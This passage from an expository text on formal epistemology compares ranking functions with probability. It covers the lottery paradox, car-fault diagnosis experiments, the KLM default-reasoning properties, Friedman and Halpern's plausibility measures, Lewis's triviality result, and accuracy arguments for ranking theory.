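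Probability gives a different result under the Lockean thesis (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), on which a person believes any claim whose probability she puts above some threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and a lottery has 100 tickets, exactly one of which will win. Each ticket has probability 0.99 of losing, so she believes that each one will lose. She also believes that one of them will win, and these beliefs can't all be true. Raising the threshold to another value below 1 doesn't help, since a larger lottery produces the same problem.

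With ranks, "some ticket wins" has rank 0. This is the smallest of the tickets' ranks for winning, so at least one ticket must have rank 0. If she treats all tickets alike, they all have rank 0, and she has no belief about whether any particular ticket will lose. Her beliefs are consistent, but she would have to be just as undecided about a single ticket in a lottery with a million tickets.

### Do small doubts matter in practice?

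Goldszmidt and Pearl thought that, outside lotteries, it was tolerable for small doubts never to add up. In 1994, two groups of researchers tested ranks on diagnosing why a car won't start.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning*, Henrion, Provan and colleagues (1994) used a Bayesian network with nine named faults, three more nodes for all unnamed causes, and ten possible observations, such as the gas gauge and the lights. They translated its probabilities into ranks with ε = 0.1, because values of 0.1 and 0.2 had done best in a preliminary test on 72 cases. Probabilities from 0.1 to 1 have rank 0, those from 0.01 to 0.1 have rank 1, and so on.

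They constructed 116 test cases. For each of the twelve faults, they started with the most likely result of every observation, then removed the observations one at a time, the most expensive first. They always kept the observation that the engine did not start. The numerical network's score was the probability it assigned to the true fault. For ranks, they divided a probability of 1 equally among the faults with the lowest rank, so the score was 1/n if the true fault was one of n such faults and 0 otherwise.

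With the original probabilities, the two methods did about equally well. Their average scores rose from about 0.15 with one observation to about 0.47 with all ten. But the faults in this network were very rare, with an average prior probability of 0.00036, so Henrion and colleagues repeated the test with more common faults. The methods remained almost indistinguishable up to an average prior of 0.034, whereas the ranks did much worse at 0.089 and 0.214.

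The translation into ranks may explain where the drop occurs. When the average prior was 0.034, the largest was 0.09, but at the next level the largest was 0.23. Any prior above 0.1 has rank 0, so from that level on, some faults were ranked as unsurprising before anyone had looked at the car.

Henrion and colleagues point out that they tested only one network, which was simple and had short chains of causes. They also derived the ranks from existing probabilities. The main practical reason for using ranks is that an expert can provide them directly, and the experiment doesn't show how well they work in that case.

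*On the Relation between Kappa Calculus and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Darwiche and Goldszmidt, 1994) compared how the two methods order six faults in a similar network, given eight combinations of evidence about the gas gauge, the lights and whether the engine turned over. With ε = 0.2, the orders agreed in all eight cases, apart from ties between ranks. With ε = 0.02, the ranks made a bad fuel pump the most plausible fault in three cases where an empty tank was the most probable. The smaller ε lost more information because it gives rank 0 to every probability above 0.02.

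The strengths of belief differed more than the orders, and Darwiche and Goldszmidt traced this to two patterns in networks. One is a chain of variables in which each is true with probability 0.8 if the previous one is true, and 0.2 if it is false. If we learn that the first is true, the next three have probabilities of 0.8, 0.68 and 0.61, and the probability keeps falling towards 0.5. With ε = 0.2, a variable differing from the previous one has rank 1. One such change is enough to make any later variable false, so its being false also has rank 1, and a person using ranks believes the hundredth variable as firmly as the second.

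The other pattern is a fork, where one cause has many effects. Suppose a hidden fault has probability 0.04, and each of several warning lights is on with probability 0.8 if the fault is present and 0.2 if it isn't. After one, two and three lights have come on, the probability that the next will be on is 0.29, 0.44 and 0.64. With the corresponding ranks for ε = 0.2, after one light the driver disbelieves that the next will be on, after two she is undecided, and after three she believes it. Further lights keep strengthening her belief in the fault, but not her belief that the next light will be on.

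So ranks seem good enough for ordering rare faults in a network like this one. They are less suitable for common faults or for judging how much to trust a long chain of inferences. A driver who wants to keep ranks but also add up equally remote faults could use Weydert's pairs of a rank and a real number.

### Default rules as comparisons

"Birds typically fly" is a default rule, which allows exceptions. In *Plausibility Measures and Default Reasoning*, Friedman and Halpern interpret such rules as comparisons of plausibility. The rule A → B, "if A, then typically B", holds if "A and B" is more plausible than "A and not B". It also holds if A has plausibility ⊥.

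Suppose the most plausible flying bird has rank 0, a penguin that doesn't fly has rank 1, and a penguin that flies has rank 2. Then birds typically fly, because rank 0 is less surprising than rank 1, and penguins typically don't, because rank 1 is less surprising than rank 2. Learning that a bird is a penguin reverses the conclusion. This could not happen if the first rule meant "all birds fly".

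Sarit Kraus, Daniel Lehmann and Menachem Magidor described six laws for default rules, now known as the KLM properties:

- Reflexivity. A → A.
- Left logical equivalence. If A and A′ are equivalent, then A → B gives A′ → B.
- Right weakening. If B entails C, then A → B gives A → C.
- And. A → B and A → C give A → (B and C).
- Or. A → C and B → C give (A or B) → C.
- Cautious monotonicity. A → B and A → C give (A and C) → B.

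Every plausibility measure satisfies the first three. Probability can violate the others, because under a probability measure A → B means that P(B|A) is greater than 1/2 (or that A has probability 0). Suppose the bus and the train are both on time with probability 0.2, only the bus with probability 0.4, and only the train with probability 0.4. The bus and the train are each typically on time, since each has probability 0.6. But they are not typically both on time, which violates And. If we learn that the train is on time, the probability that the bus is on time falls to 1/3, which violates cautious monotonicity.

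Friedman and Halpern found two conditions that guarantee all six laws:

- A2. If A, B and C are pairwise disjoint, Pl(A or B) > Pl(C) and Pl(A or C) > Pl(B), then Pl(A) > Pl(B or C).
- A3. If Pl(A) = Pl(B) = ⊥, then Pl(A or B) = ⊥.

A plausibility measure is called qualitative if it satisfies both A2 and A3. The KLM properties hold throughout a class of plausibility measures exactly when every measure in the class is qualitative. A2 restates the And law and also yields cautious monotonicity and most of the Or law. A3 covers the remaining case of Or, in which the conditions have plausibility ⊥.

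In the example, let A be "both on time", B "only the bus" and C "only the train". "A or B" is more likely than C, and "A or C" is more likely than B, by 0.6 to 0.4 in each case. But A2 fails because the probabilities of B and C add up to 0.8, while A has a probability of only 0.2.

A2 and A3 both hold when the sum is the maximum. For A2, let a, b and c be the possibilities of A, B and C, and suppose that max(a, b) > c and max(a, c) > b. If b ≥ a, the first inequality gives b > c and the second gives c > b, which is a contradiction, so a > b. The same argument with b and c exchanged shows that a > c. Therefore a > max(b, c). A3 holds because the maximum of 0 and 0 is 0. Both proofs also work for ranks, with the order reversed. Neither proof uses a product, so min-based and product-based possibility support the same default rules.

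A probability measure also satisfies A2 if each world is more probable than all less probable worlds together, as when the driver assigns 0.6 to a flat battery, 0.3 to an empty tank and 0.1 to a broken starter. A3 holds for every probability measure but fails for some belief functions, such as the one for the misshapen coin.

*Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part I* draws the corresponding conclusion for belief, which is that giving it reasonable properties requires a qualitative measure.

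### Why so many systems obey the same laws

The KLM properties also characterise systems that look different from ranks. In one, a person partially orders the worlds by how normal they are, and A → B holds if B is true in all the most normal worlds where A is true. Another, ε-semantics, uses a sequence of probability measures, and A → B holds if P(B|A) approaches 1 along the sequence. Judea Pearl found it remarkable that two such different interpretations lead to the same conclusions.

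Friedman and Halpern explain the agreement by translating each system into qualitative plausibility measures. They also show that no further default rule follows from a finite set of rules if the class of measures is rich enough. A class is rich enough if, for any list of mutually exclusive statements, it contains a measure that makes each statement more plausible than the next and assigns ⊥ to the last. All the usual systems meet this condition. According to Friedman and Halpern, differences appear between the systems if the rules can make general statements about individuals.

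The And law holds in ε-semantics because the probabilities approach 1. With fixed probabilities, however high, enough premises can lead to a very improbable conclusion, so Mura (2021), in *Bypassing Lewis' Triviality Results*, calls it somewhat misleading to say that such inferences preserve high probability. For example, in a fair lottery with 100 tickets and one winner, each of tickets 1 to 99 has probability 0.99 of losing, but the conclusion that they will all lose has probability 0.01.

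### Why red birds fly

The KLM properties are too weak for much everyday reasoning. From "birds typically fly" alone, they don't let us conclude that red birds typically fly, since some ranking function that fits this rule makes red birds an exception. Goldszmidt and Pearl solve this by using only the ranking function that fits the rules and gives every world the lowest possible rank. If "birds typically fly" is the only rule, worlds with a bird that doesn't fly have rank 1 and all other worlds have rank 0. A red bird that flies then has rank 0 and one that doesn't has rank 1, so red birds typically fly.

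The method also handles penguins if we add that they are birds and typically don't fly. A non-flying penguin then has rank 1 and a flying one rank 2. But if we also add "birds typically have wings", a non-flying penguin has rank 1 with or without wings, because breaking two rules of this kind raises the rank no more than breaking one. So we can't conclude that penguins have wings.

Goldszmidt and Pearl also let people make some rules stronger than others. If we make the rule about wings one degree stronger than the rule about flying, a wingless bird has rank at least 2. A non-flying penguin with wings still has rank 1, so penguins typically have wings. But the person who writes the rules has to supply these strengths.

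### Can a conditional have a plausibility of its own?

A default rule compares the plausibilities of two events but has no plausibility of its own. Robert Stalnaker proposed that "if A, then C" is itself an event and that its probability equals P(C|A). In 1976, David Lewis proved that this equation trivialises probability under mild conditions. Raidl (2019) asks in *Lewis' Triviality for Quasi Probabilities* whether the proof still works if we replace probability with another measure.

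Raidl's quasi probabilities have a sum for disjoint events and a rule that calculates Pl(U|V) from Pl(U and V) and Pl(V). Learning V and then V′ must also give the same result as learning both at once. Ranks meet these conditions. Write A > C for the event that "if A, then C" is true, and suppose that "A and C" and "A and not C" are both more plausible than ⊥. If Stalnaker's equation holds before and after a person learns something, the proof goes as follows:

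1. Reasoning by cases gives Pl(A > C) = (Pl(A > C|C) ⊗ Pl(C)) ⊕ (Pl(A > C|not C) ⊗ Pl(not C)).
2. After the person learns C, the equation gives Pl(A > C|C) = Pl(C|A and C) = ⊤.
3. After the person learns "not C", it gives Pl(A > C|not C) = Pl(C|A and not C) = ⊥.
4. Hence Pl(A > C) = Pl(C), and by the equation again Pl(C|A) = Pl(C).

So A would never make any difference to C. In the cold morning example, the probability of failure would have to be the same whether or not we know that the battery is flat, but it is 0.9 if we know and 0.099 if we don't. The corresponding ranks are 0 and 1, so ranks have the same problem.

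Raidl concludes that the equation fails whenever three mutually exclusive events are all possible, but this needs an exception. The last step of his proof assumes that adding a value above ⊥ to ⊤ must give something other than ⊤. This is true for probabilities but not for ranks, where the minimum of 0 and any other rank is 0. Suppose a person gives rank 0 to every world she hasn't ruled out. Then κ(C|A) equals κ(A and C) for every possible A, so the event "A and C" satisfies Stalnaker's equation, however many worlds there are. This exception is of little use because it allows no degrees of disbelief. If she considers at least three worlds possible and disbelieves one of them to a finite degree, some A makes a difference to some C, and the equation fails.

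We can avoid the result by denying that a conditional is an ordinary event. On de Finetti's view, "C if A" is undetermined when A is false, and Mura discusses logics based on this idea. In a 2026 blog post, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that these logics give wrong results for conditionals joined with "and". For example, in "the car fails if the battery is flat, and it starts if the battery is sound", one of the two conditions must be false, so one part is undetermined and the whole sentence could never be true.

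If we count a conjunction as true when one part is true and the other undetermined, then the conjunction of a conditional and a tautology is true whenever the conditional's condition is false. On the cold morning, "the car starts if the battery is flat" has probability 0.1. Joining it to a tautology raises the probability to 0.91, the probability that the battery is sound or the car starts.

### Are ranks less accurate than probabilities?

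Branden Fitelson and David McCarthy object to ranks on grounds of accuracy. Raidl and Spohn (2020) set out this objection and reply to it in *An Accuracy Argument in Favor of Ranking Theory*.

Fitelson and McCarthy look only at how a person orders events by credibility. In each world, the order gets a penalty of 2 for every false event ranked above a true one and 1 for every true event ranked equal to a false one. They chose these numbers so that, for some probability measure, ordering events by that measure minimises the expected penalty. An order is unacceptable if another one has no higher penalty in any world and a lower penalty in at least one. Orders that come from a probability measure pass this test if the measure gives every possible event a positive probability.

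Orders derived from ranks can fail it. Suppose exactly one of three causes is to blame for the car's failure, and the driver gives the battery rank 0, the tank rank 1 and the starter rank 2. To order all events from disbelieved to believed, we subtract the rank of each event from the rank of its negation. "Tank" and "tank or starter" both get 0 − 1 = −1, and "battery" and "battery or starter" both get 1 − 0 = 1. If the starter is to blame, the first event in each pair is false and the second is true, so both ties count against her.

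The probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give the same order without the ties. If we count only strict comparisons between a true and a false event, the two orders compare as follows:

| To blame | Ranks: wrong | Ranks: right | Probabilities: wrong | Probabilities: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Tank | 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Starter | 6 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

If the starter is to blame, the order from the ranks costs 6 × 2 + 2 = 14, while the order from the probabilities costs 12. The two orders cost the same in each of the other two worlds, so the order from the ranks is unacceptable.

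Raidl and Spohn accept that ranks fail this test but argue that it already favours probability, since Fitelson and McCarthy set the penalties for wrong comparisons using expected penalties under a probability measure. They propose a different test, inspired by William James's advice to believe truth as well as avoid error. Correct strict comparisons earn credit, and ties count neither for nor against a person. She should first minimise wrong comparisons in as many worlds as possible, then maximise right ones in those worlds, and then do the same for the remaining worlds. The test compares only orders that agree about single worlds, and Raidl and Spohn prove that an order passes if and only if it comes from ranks.

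Their theorem depends on slightly modifying how they count comparisons. On the simple counts in the table, the probabilities would still score better, with the same number of wrong comparisons and two more right ones. Raidl and Spohn admit that they designed their measure to fit ranking theory, and don't claim it is better than Fitelson and McCarthy's. They conclude that accuracy can't settle the choice between ways of representing belief, because each can have a plausible accuracy measure that supports it.

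Raidl and Spohn also give an argument that doesn't depend on how we weigh mistakes. An order that comes from ranks always makes no wrong strict comparisons in at least one world. An order that comes from probabilities has such a world only if some world has a probability of at least 1/2. In a fair lottery with 100 tickets, probability makes "this ticket loses" more credible than "this ticket wins" for every ticket, so one of these comparisons is certain to be wrong. Raidl and Spohn count this against probability because they think it should at least be possible to avoid all such mistakes. Fitelson and McCarthy reject the requirement that beliefs be consistent and closed under deduction, partly because of the lottery, so they have no reason to accept this objection.
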